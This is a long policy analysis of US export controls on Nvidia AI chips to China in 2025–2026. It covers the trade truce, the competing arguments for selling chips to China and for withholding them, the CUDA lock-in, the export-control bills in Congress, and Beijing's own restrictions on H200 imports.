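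Trump and Xi agreed on the truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Trump lowered tariffs, while China agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, buy soybeans again and pause controls on rare earths, a group of metals that car and chip manufacturers need. China had begun to require export licenses for several of these metals in April 2025, and the shortages that followed threatened factories in the United States and Europe. The shortages showed that China had strong leverage, because American manufacturers had no quick substitute.

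Washington's main export-control concession in the truce was to suspend the affiliates rule for a year. Companies need a license to send American goods to organizations on BIS's blacklist, called the Entity List. A blacklisted company could get around this by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The affiliates rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, closed that loophole by automatically extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted organizations, and it covered far more than chips.

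At the April hearing, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked about bringing the rule back. Lutnick agreed that the rule was "smart" but said it was "part of the balance" of the wider trade deal. He called the relationship with China a "delicate balance" and said that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, handled the China talks while he concentrated "on the rest of the world".

This supports leaving the chip limits alone. If Washington relaxed them outside a deal, it would give away something it might later trade for rare earths. If it tightened them, Beijing might cut off the rare earths again. Lutnick reportedly made the second point on November 5, 2026, in an Oval Office discussion of measures against the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. Caputo and Curi cite sources who say he warned that the measures "will start a trade war with China", and that other officials answered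 that China was already doing what he feared. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick earlier that day, and would not immediately comment on the article's other allegations, including that Lutnick resisted tighter rules.

The warning was soon tested when, on November 16, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip exports to several third countries and on renting computing power to Chinese companies. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", but two days later Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. No trade war had started by then, but it was too early to say that Lutnick was wrong, because China had slower ways to respond. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) notes that the ministry had threatened countermeasures,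 and that China's suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals with many industrial and military uses, was to expire later in November.

Keeping the controls unchanged also has smaller benefits than Lutnick's argument implies. A year into the truce, Chinese rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official quoted there, said that China had learned not to fulfill its side of a promise all at once. Lutnick could reply that a poor supply is better than none, but a critic could answer that if Beijing is going to ration rare earths whatever Washington does, the United States gains very little from its restraint.

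The truce is only a temporary reason to leave the controls where they are. During Xi's visit in September, the two governments extended it by two months, to January 10, 2027, and they presumably meant the suspended rules to stay suspended with it. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the main issue was what it would take to extend the truce again, and that the focus of the dispute had moved from tariffs to export controls. If so, either side could naturally bring chip limits into the negotiations. An official who defends the present limits as "part of the balance" has accepted that they could change in exchange for the right concessions, which is hard to reconcile with "under any circumstance".

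### What three Trump-Xi meetings settled

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They announced no easing of chip controls at any of the three meetings.

The May meeting looked like the best opportunity. Jensen Huang joined the American delegation at the last minute, boarding in Alaska, and the H200 sales were at an impasse that the two presidents could easily have resolved. But Greer said afterwards that they had not discussed chip export controls, and neither government mentioned them in its official account. Trump told reporters about a conversation on shared AI safety standards, and China announced an AI dialogue between the two governments, according to CSIS.

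Lutnick's forecast was about the September meeting, which ran for three days and produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, a promise of faster work on military crisis communications and further cooperation through a Board of Trade. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the outcome as short of a major breakthrough. Reuters' *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (Holland and Brunnstrom, 2026) reports that major differences over trade and AI remained unresolved. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) also lists technology competition among the questions left open. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the May and September meetings together also produced an extension of the truce and a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

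Lutnick was right about the result. It is harder to know whether he was right that easing the controls would not come up, since either president could have raised it privately.

Chips did come up in Shenzhen, at least by Trump's account. He said he and Xi had talked about AI through dinner. *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok, Trump Akui Sempat Singgung Mundurnya Bos* (Diniar, 2026), an Indonesian report that draws on Reuters, includes the prospects for semiconductor trade among the topics. Trump added that he did not want to tell a company like Nvidia that it could make chips but not sell them. When asked the next day whether he was considering easing the export bans after seeing Xi, he said, "We're talking about a very comprehensive deal with China." The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce. The new American restrictions took effect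 on the day of the meeting.

The forecast therefore held up, but that does little to confirm Lutnick's reasoning. The two governments could have left the controls alone because China had no use for a better offer, as he thought, because neither wanted to risk the truce over them, or because Trump would have had trouble defending a concession in Congress. Beijing also seems to care a good deal about the controls, whatever it thinks of the H200. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team before he and Xi met again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

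## The American cases for selling more and for selling nothing

Lutnick wanted to leave the chip controls alone, and critics on both sides disagreed. Nvidia and some sympathetic analysts think restrictions on sales to China have hurt the United States, because Chinese developers who can't buy American chips learn to do without them. Many members of Congress and several Washington policy institutes think China should get no advanced American chips at all. Both groups cite China's reluctance to buy the H200 as evidence for their view.

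### The case for selling

Jensen Huang has argued for years that Nvidia should be in China. In South Korea in October 2025, he told reporters that taking part in the Chinese market was "really good for America" and for China too. *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China* (Hawkins and Xiao, 2025) reports that when asked whether he planned to sell Blackwell there, he said, "I hope so someday." He had not yet applied for a license.

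Nvidia's main argument is that Chinese developers who can't get American chips will turn to Chinese ones, and that once they have rewritten their software for Huawei, they will have little reason to come back. Lutnick largely shared this view in July 2025.

Another argument for selling is that every order that goes to Nvidia deprives Huawei of money and practice. Designing an AI chip costs about the same whether the company sells ten thousand or a million. Factories get better at making a chip by making a lot of them, and big customers find its faults. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, defended selling the H20 on these grounds in July 2025, saying that the United States should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could win much of it with a weaker chip.

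The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is weaker. Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). But in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia made a profit of about $73 billion after spending about $13 billion on research and development. It could have lost all its Chinese revenue and still paid for the research several times over.

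By December 2026 Huang was putting his case much more cautiously. He had left his post in November and returned on the 23rd, after what Nvidia called input from "senior levels" of the US government, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026). Ten days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, but he did not ask the senators to allow more sales to China. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the country is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and that Americans should get the best chips first and in greater numbers than anyone else.

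### How software ties a developer to a chip

The dependence argument relies largely on CUDA, the software Nvidia released in 2007 for programming its chips. A small program called a kernel carries out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, by specifying which part of the chip does what and when each part fetches its numbers from memory. Nvidia has spent almost twenty years writing very fast kernels, and it gives them away in libraries that run only on its own chips.

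Most AI researchers describe a model in a free framework such as PyTorch, which picks the kernels, so they never write one themselves. In principle, moving to Huawei's chips only requires having PyTorch use Huawei's kernels instead. Huawei supplies a set of them with CANN, its counterpart to CUDA.

A kernel may be missing on the new chip, or may run at a fraction of its proper speed. A company that has written its own kernels for unusual parts of its model has to rewrite them for a chip with a different layout. Small differences in rounding can spoil a training run days after it starts, and finding the cause takes a long time. The software that coordinates thousands of chips also has to be retuned. The main burdens are the time this takes skilled engineers and the months it delays the next model.

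That cost matters much less to a large buyer. Suppose moving costs a company $50 million and Chinese chips would then save it 20% on hardware. A company that spends $100 million on chips would save $20 million and should stay with Nvidia, while one that spends $5 billion would save $1 billion and should move. The companies with the biggest H200 licenses, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, are therefore among those least locked in to CUDA. Much of the work also needs doing only once, because once one Chinese company fixes a kernel, others can use it. A government willing to bear the early losses can get a whole industry to switch, even if no single company would choose to go first.

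In August 2025 the Republican congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to Lutnick about a Financial Times report on DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI start-up. According to the report, DeepSeek had tried to train its latest model on Huawei chips at the Chinese Communist Party's insistence, but had failed because of persistent technical problems. By June 2026, according to Brookings, DeepSeek had optimized its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Moving a finished model to different chips is easier than moving its training, so V4 doesn't prove that DeepSeek can do without Nvidia, but it does show that part of the lock-in was overcome within a year. AI models can now do much of the work of rewriting code for different chips, which should weaken the remaining lock-in.

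### The case against selling

Opponents of the sales argue that China has engineers, electricity and money, but not enough advanced chips. On December 12, 2025, four days after Trump announced the H200 decision, Moolenaar sent Lutnick a second letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). In it he quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis: "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints." If that is right, a chip is worth more to China than its price suggests, because China already has the buildings and power stations to use it.

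Moolenaar was answering a Bloomberg report that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system had impressed White House officials, who thought it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of Blackwell chips. He agreed that Huawei's system was faster, but pointed out that it used more than five times as many chips, 384 against 72, which is a drawback for a country short of chips. He thought the contest depended on each country's total compute, and that China was far behind on that measure.

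The military argument follows from the chips being general-purpose. An H200 that trains a shopping assistant can also train software to pick out targets in satellite images. In his August letter, Moolenaar described a hypothetical case in which Iran buys Chinese drone swarms with AI navigation and uses them against American or Israeli units.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made the same argument in broader terms at Huang's hearing. She said she had never met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang doesn't want that either, but he and Warren disagree about whether selling H200s to a company like Tencent amounts to it. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman,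 said "that door must be slammed shut" if advanced chips were going to China.

The commercial objection is less familiar and in some ways stronger. Moolenaar wrote in August that selling China even moderately better chips than it can make would "directly undermine" American AI developers and cloud companies. Chinese developers publish many of their models for free and, by one estimate that Brookings cites, charge on average about a sixth as much as American companies for using them. A shortage of chips limits how many customers they can serve. An H200 in Alibaba's data center therefore helps Alibaba compete with Google and OpenAI, which also use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's interest here differs from that of the American AI industry, although Huang tends to speak as if they were the same.

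Opponents of selling chips to China may still support exports to other countries. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the United States should export its compute, "just not to China." Selling elsewhere partly answers the worry about Nvidia's revenue, because as long as other buyers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, a ban on sales to China changes who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells.

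### How the two sides answer each other

Huang answered the military argument on CNN in July 2025. "We don't have to worry about that," he said, because Beijing knew it could not rely on American technology that "could be limited at any time." The Taipei Times (2025) called this optimistic. His reply also damages his own case, because if the risk of a cutoff is enough to keep the Chinese army away from Nvidia, it also gives Beijing a reason to keep Alibaba and Tencent away. Huang could say that companies care more about next year's products than armies do, and Chinese companies did want the chips, but they needed their government's permission to import them.

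The best-known reply to the CUDA argument came from Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. In a letter to The Wall Street Journal, he argued that approved sales would "train Chinese engineers and accelerate domestic substitution". Singleton (2025) accepted that some smuggled chips get through, but said they arrive in lots too small and irregular for large-scale training, and without a warranty. Licensed sales, he argued, would give China steady supply and Nvidia's technical support, and Beijing could shut the Americans out once its engineers had learned enough.

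Singleton's point about reliable supply is stronger than his point about skill. He is right that some of the skill carries over, since an engineer who has kept ten thousand Nvidia chips working together for a month knows a good deal that would help with ten thousand Huawei chips. But Chinese engineers had been using CUDA for many years before the H200 offer, so one more generation of Hopper chips would probably not teach them much.

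The two sides also disagree about how far behind China is. Huang has said China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the license approvals, disputes this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview about the size of China's compute shortfall.

Neither answer fully supports its author's position. If Huang is right, withholding chips does little harm to China, but an old Nvidia chip won't keep Chinese developers loyal for long if they can buy a nearly equal one at home. If McGuire is right, withholding chips hurts China a great deal, but Chinese developers would also have every reason to keep using Nvidia if they could, which is a premise of the dependence argument. The case for selling is most persuasive when the Chinese alternative is bad, which is also when a sale gives China the most.

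### The rolling technical threshold

Moolenaar tried to avoid this problem in his August 2025 letter, which proposed a "rolling technical threshold" based on what China could make. He accepted that sales could keep China dependent on American hardware. But he objected to ranking the chips against America's best, as Lutnick did, because a limit set that way rises whenever Nvidia improves its chips.

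American companies could sell chips at most marginally better than the best chip China could make at home in commercially useful numbers. US intelligence agencies would assess China's abilities every year, and BIS would turn the assessment into limits on four properties of a chip: its TPP, its TPP relative to its area, the speed of its connections to other chips and its memory speed.

Enough modest chips can add up to a great deal of compute, so Moolenaar also proposed a cap. China's total, counting both the chips it made and those it bought, could not exceed 10% of the American total. If *U* is American compute, *C* is what China makes and *S* is what American companies sell it, then

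C + S ≤ 0.10 × U, so S ≤ 0.10 × U − C

If the United States has 100 units and China makes 4, American companies can sell China 6. If China makes 9, they can sell it 1. As China improves, the threshold lets Nvidia sell better chips, but the cap lets it sell fewer. Once China makes more than 10 units, sales stop and the cap has no more effect, because Huawei doesn't need a BIS license to make chips in China.

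The same threshold would apply to rented chips. Chinese customers could use chips within that limit through American cloud companies, which would verify their identities, log each job, and turn away military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model. Moolenaar thought this would tie customers to American technology as effectively as a sale would. It might also be safer, since a cloud company can end a rental but a seller can't take back a chip.

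Moolenaar left open whether the 10% applies to each year's new chips or to everything in use, which determines whether the cap would have allowed any sales. He wrote that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying around 14 million. If all chips are counted as equal, which is crude, a yearly cap would have been 1.4 million and left room for 1.2 million sales, more than the 879,868 chips BIS had approved by May 2026. For compute already in use, Moolenaar's December letter relies on a count by the research group Epoch AI, which put the US share of the world total at about 75% and China's at about 15%, or a fifth of the American figure. Nvidia could have sold China nothing under that reading because China would already have been at twice the cap.

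The threshold also depends on which Chinese chip is used for comparison. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500, so the H200 is about 27% more powerful, and its memory is about 50% faster. That difference could just about be called marginal. In August Moolenaar treated the 910C as China's leading chip. In December he cited a finding by the analysis firm TechInsights that its critical components came from Taiwan and South Korea, doubted that China could make it at scale, and described the H200 as "generations beyond" what China could make. If the 910C doesn't count as Chinese, the limit falls well below the H200.

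BIS did not adopt the plan, and the ceiling in its January 2026 rule does not depend on what China can make. This is odd, because Lutnick said in July 2025 that he aimed to stay one step ahead of Chinese chipmakers, and Moolenaar's threshold would do that fairly exactly. The plan's main weakness is that a chip only slightly better than Huawei's gives Beijing very little reason to accept the risk of a cutoff.

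### What each side concludes from China's reluctance

Supporters of trade with China blame American policy for the weak sales. Brookings argued in June 2026 that Chinese regulators no longer regard American chip companies as reliable partners, and that Chinese companies could not go back to Nvidia even if they wanted to. It cited a 2025 warning from its China analyst Kyle Chan that the export controls were near a "point of no return", and concluded that they had passed it. Brookings considers it too late to offer China a better chip, and advises Washington not to lose other markets as well by extending the controls to more countries or shutting out Chinese models.

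Brookings overstated its case in saying that American companies had no share of the Chinese market and no prospect of recovering their old position. Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales there in a later quarter, so the first claim did not stay true, though those sales still left American companies far from their old position.

The timing also suggests that sudden changes in the controls may have done more to drive China away than the controls themselves. Chinese companies put up with the 2022 limits and bought hundreds of thousands of H20s in 2024. Beijing turned them away from the chip only after Washington had blocked it and then allowed it again within a few months. If the sudden changes were the main cause, the remedy is to stop changing the rules, which is closer to Lutnick's advice than to Huang's.

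Opponents of the sales think Beijing would have pursued self-reliance with or without them. *US-China* (Scissors, 2026), another American Enterprise Institute article, argues that Huang and others have failed to grasp Xi's intention to make China less dependent on the world and ignored his successes so far. The article's full title, which says you can't addict someone who has their own lab, mocks Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers addicted. On this view the offer was needless, because American chips would not have created the dependence that was supposed to justify selling them.

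This explains the refusal well, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for denial. If compute is China's scarcest input, Beijing gave up something valuable by keeping H200s out, and if its plan for self-reliance is already succeeding, American controls are delaying China less than their supporters hope. The most sensible reply is that Chinese companies and the Chinese government want different things. Brookings itself says that Chinese AI companies would be "delighted" to have more American compute, but the government may be willing to let them suffer for a few years.

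Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls whom Brookings quotes with approval, writes that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and give Chinese developers less reason to adapt their software to local chips. He therefore thinks the sales would have worked more or less as Huang and Lutnick said, which comes close to settling that part of the dispute. The same effect was also a good reason for Beijing to refuse.

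### The bills in Congress

Opponents of the sales were close to winning in Congress by December 2026. They were working through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers like to attach measures to it that might fail alone. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control bills aimed at China: AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH.

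The AI OVERWATCH Act is the bill that deals directly with sales. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, introduced it on April 30 with three Democrats, including Warren, and two other Republicans, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The bill would require a license for each sale of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and other "countries of concern", and rule out blanket approvals. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defense bill includes it.

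The bill would bar BIS from licensing the strongest chips for those countries for 18 months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant described this as a ban on any Nvidia chip, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says it applies to chips of Blackwell's class. The H200 would remain available case by case. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and the bill also covers Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centers.

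The ban is more limited than it sounds. If it becomes law at the end of 2026, it will expire in the middle of 2028. Trump said in November that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, so on that timetable the ban would expire before it stopped him from doing anything. The 30-day window may also be weak. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, but a president can veto a resolution to block one, and Congress has never stopped a sale that way. The window's main effect might be to publicize licenses, which BIS normally keeps confidential.

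The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips that companies ship abroad. These measures are meant to show when a chip licensed for one country has ended up in another. The act would not change what Nvidia may sell to China.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of chipmaking equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines in China. Faisal reports that, after negotiations, they would instead need American permission to do so. A supporter of chip sales could reasonably vote for this bill, because China stays dependent on Nvidia only as long as it can't make good chips itself.

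The GAIN AI Act, an older bill that is not part of the package, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The Senate passed a version in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Part of it survives in the January 2026 license rule, which bars sales to China that would delay American orders. Huang testified that Americans should get the best chips first, which is close to the idea his company had opposed. Banks told him at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against the bill, and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

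Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, Nvidia having already lobbied before, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026), a report from a small AI news site. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had both passed versions of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Allegations about Huang and smuggled chips then gave the bills new momentum. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported on November 11 that senior lawmakers from both parties were citing the allegations as a reason for tighter controls.

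Scott was the last obstacle, because his committee has authority over export controls. On December 3, the morning of Huang's hearing, he supported the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. None of the three was law yet, because Congress still had to release and pass the final text and Trump had to sign it.

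Banks says that over 60% of Americans oppose sending China the highest-end chips. But in the survey he cited, from the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57% supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips and 36% opposed them. On a broader question, 64% said chip policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of American companies' freedom to sell.

The administration's clearest objection came from Bessent, who thought the existing rules were enough. "We just need them enforced," he told Fox News on November 15. The same day, as Stanciuc notes, Bloomberg reported that a bipartisan bill could pass within weeks. It was almost certainly the package Bessent opposed, because it covered both AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

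He has a point about smuggling, which is already illegal. A new ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would not stop a shell company that ignores the existing one, although the tracking in the Chip Security Act is a way to enforce the rules. He is less convincing on AI OVERWATCH, whose supporters worry about what the administration might choose to allow. The Commerce Department wrote the present limits and can rewrite them without Congress, as it did for the H200 in January. It changed its rules again the day after Bessent spoke, this time to tighten them.

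## Why Beijing held its companies back

US rules govern only the export of chips to China. A Chinese company with a US license for the H200 also needed its own government's permission to import it, and in the first half of 2026 that permission hardly ever led to a delivery. When Lutnick said "the Chinese" had not taken up the offer, he did not distinguish between the companies that wanted the chips and the government that was holding those companies back.

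By December 2025 Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, according to *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Those orders would be worth about $54 billion, and Nvidia had only 700,000 of the chips in stock. Buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, so the figure probably exaggerates demand. Even so, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent clearly wanted the H200.

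### The agencies that decide

At least five Chinese agencies help decide whether companies can import advanced AI chips. The industry and commerce ministries approve purchases, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, sets the conditions, according to Aaj News' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* (2026). The customs service can stop chips at the border. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, handles data security. By August the NDRC was deciding on each H200 purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

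The agencies publish very little of this. Officials usually call companies to a meeting or send them a notice, and companies comply because the same regulators can fine them or make trouble for their other businesses. The government can then change its mind without repealing a formal ban, and there is no formal ban that Washington could challenge under world trade rules. Because so little is published, most of what outsiders know about Chinese import policy comes from unnamed people talking to reporters.

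Chinese officials disagree about the chips. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute distinguishes "security hawks" from "development boosters". She says earlier openings for the H200 came to nothing because Beijing slowed purchases while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen dependence on the United States.

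### The H20 in 2025

Chinese regulators were already steering AI companies away from Nvidia's H20, then the strongest chip it could sell them, in September 2024, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Meyer (2024), *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*. Companies seem to have largely ignored the advice. Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the quarter that ended in April 2025 to the next, so Chinese companies must still have been spending billions on the chip more than six months after the guidance.

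The US government ended those sales in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. NVIDIA (2025) warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308.

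In July the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it would grant licenses. Jensen Huang took the news to Beijing, where he signed autographs at a banquet for 1,000 guests. The mood changed quickly after he flew home (Cao and Ji, 2026, *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice*).

Lutnick contributed to this with his CNBC remarks about the fourth-best chip and "addicted" Chinese developers, which he made on July 15, while Huang's visit was still in the news. Bessent also said publicly that the H20 was not advanced. Chinese skepticism about the chip rose sharply after the two men's remarks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). China's commerce ministry denied that it had asked Washington to release the chip. On July 21 the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, warned that foreign chips might contain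 deliberate "backdoors", hidden features that let the manufacturer control a device remotely.

Ten days later the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks. In its statement, summarized in Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the agency pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It named no expert and described no test of an H20. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", Fortune (2025) reported.

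A summons is a mild step in Chinese law, not a penalty. A company would face a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for the sort of violation the CAC had in mind. But a summons can lead to a formal cybersecurity review, and Nvidia had reason to fear one. The CAC opened such a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many companies under no such obligation became wary of buying them.

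On August 11 Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China in return for the licenses. He had asked Huang for 20%. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) quotes him as telling Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something". He also called the H20 "obsolete", which probably made it harder for Nvidia to sell.

The next day Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20 for several weeks, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work. Later that month the Financial Times reported a much broader halt. The CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop placing new H20 orders until it finished a security review, and the NDRC had asked companies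 not to buy any Nvidia chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

The Financial Times linked the halt to Lutnick's interview, which some senior Chinese leaders found "insulting". Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* notes that talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, the nineteenth-century conflicts through which Britain forced its opium trade on China. Lutnick, who complained in 2026 that China wasn't buying American chips, may therefore have helped to stop it buying them in 2025. His part was probably modest, because regulators had been discouraging H20 purchases for ten months before he spoke, and the Financial Times says only that his remarks made them try harder.

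On August 27 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that some Chinese customers had received American licenses but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. She thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the political problems eased. Washington had not yet written the 15% charge into any regulation, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). In November Kress said that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). VectorShift, which summarizes company results, puts H20 sales in that quarter at about $50 million.

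### The H200, from January to August 2026

Beijing's policy on the H200 was less consistent. In the first days of January it reportedly asked some companies to pause their orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). The following week, just as BIS was issuing its license rule, Chinese customs officials told their agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Other officials called in technology companies and told them to buy it only when necessary. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters the wording was "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons. Exceptions were under discussion for universities and research.

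Two weeks later, while Huang was visiting China, the government approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*, another Reuters report, says that officials were still deciding on the conditions. DeepSeek received a similar approval by the end of the month. One condition, according to MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026), required companies to buy Nvidia and domestic chips in a 70 to 30 ratio. If the ratio applied to the number of chips, the buyers of 400,000 H200s would also have had to buy about 171,000 Chinese chips.

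The approvals did not lead to deliveries. Huang said that nobody had told Nvidia about them and that he believed Beijing was still finalizing the license. A source told Reuters that the licenses were too restrictive and that customers weren't turning them into orders. By May, some Chinese companies had told Nvidia they could not go through with orders they had already placed. Kress said that month, "We are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country."

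In July the government loosened its position again. It told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). They also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. The total for all companies might be below 200,000, which Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, puts at less than half of what they had requested. Beijing had reportedly approved more than twice that many for just three companies in January, in an earlier loosening that failed.

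This time some chips arrived. On August 18 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks and that a few other companies could soon get similar shipments. The week before, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had told Chinese customers that they could order H200 products again, subject to NDRC approval.

### The Hong Kong condition

Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside mainland China, according to the same Financial Times report, summarized in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing would let them install the chips in Hong Kong, a Chinese city with its own customs border. The newspaper said the US allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s. On that figure, ByteDance and Tencent had each brought in about 10% of their allowance and had some 90,000 chips left to place.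 The license records from May give each of them 75,000 Nvidia chips, which would leave about 65,000.

Chinese companies could not send those chips to Singapore or Malaysia, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security normally refuses licenses for their data centers abroad. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, while Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland. Hong Kong, along with tiny Macau, is therefore nearly the only place that satisfies both governments' rules.

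Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* says Hong Kong has too few data centers and may not have enough electricity, and that people familiar with the matter hope Beijing will gradually relax the restriction. A company with permission from both Washington and Beijing could therefore still have nowhere to run the chips. Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, mostly for Chinese customers. A server with eight of them draws around 10 kilowatts, so the whole stock would need some 625 megawatts before cooling, about the output of a fair-sized power station.

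### What American officials said

American officials attributed the delay to Beijing. At the Senate hearing in April, Lutnick said the Chinese central government wanted investment to stay with its own chip industry. Trump gave a similar explanation on May 15, as he flew home from Beijing. He said China "chose not to" allow the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Greer, the trade representative, said the same day that any movement was now up to China, without suggesting a motive.

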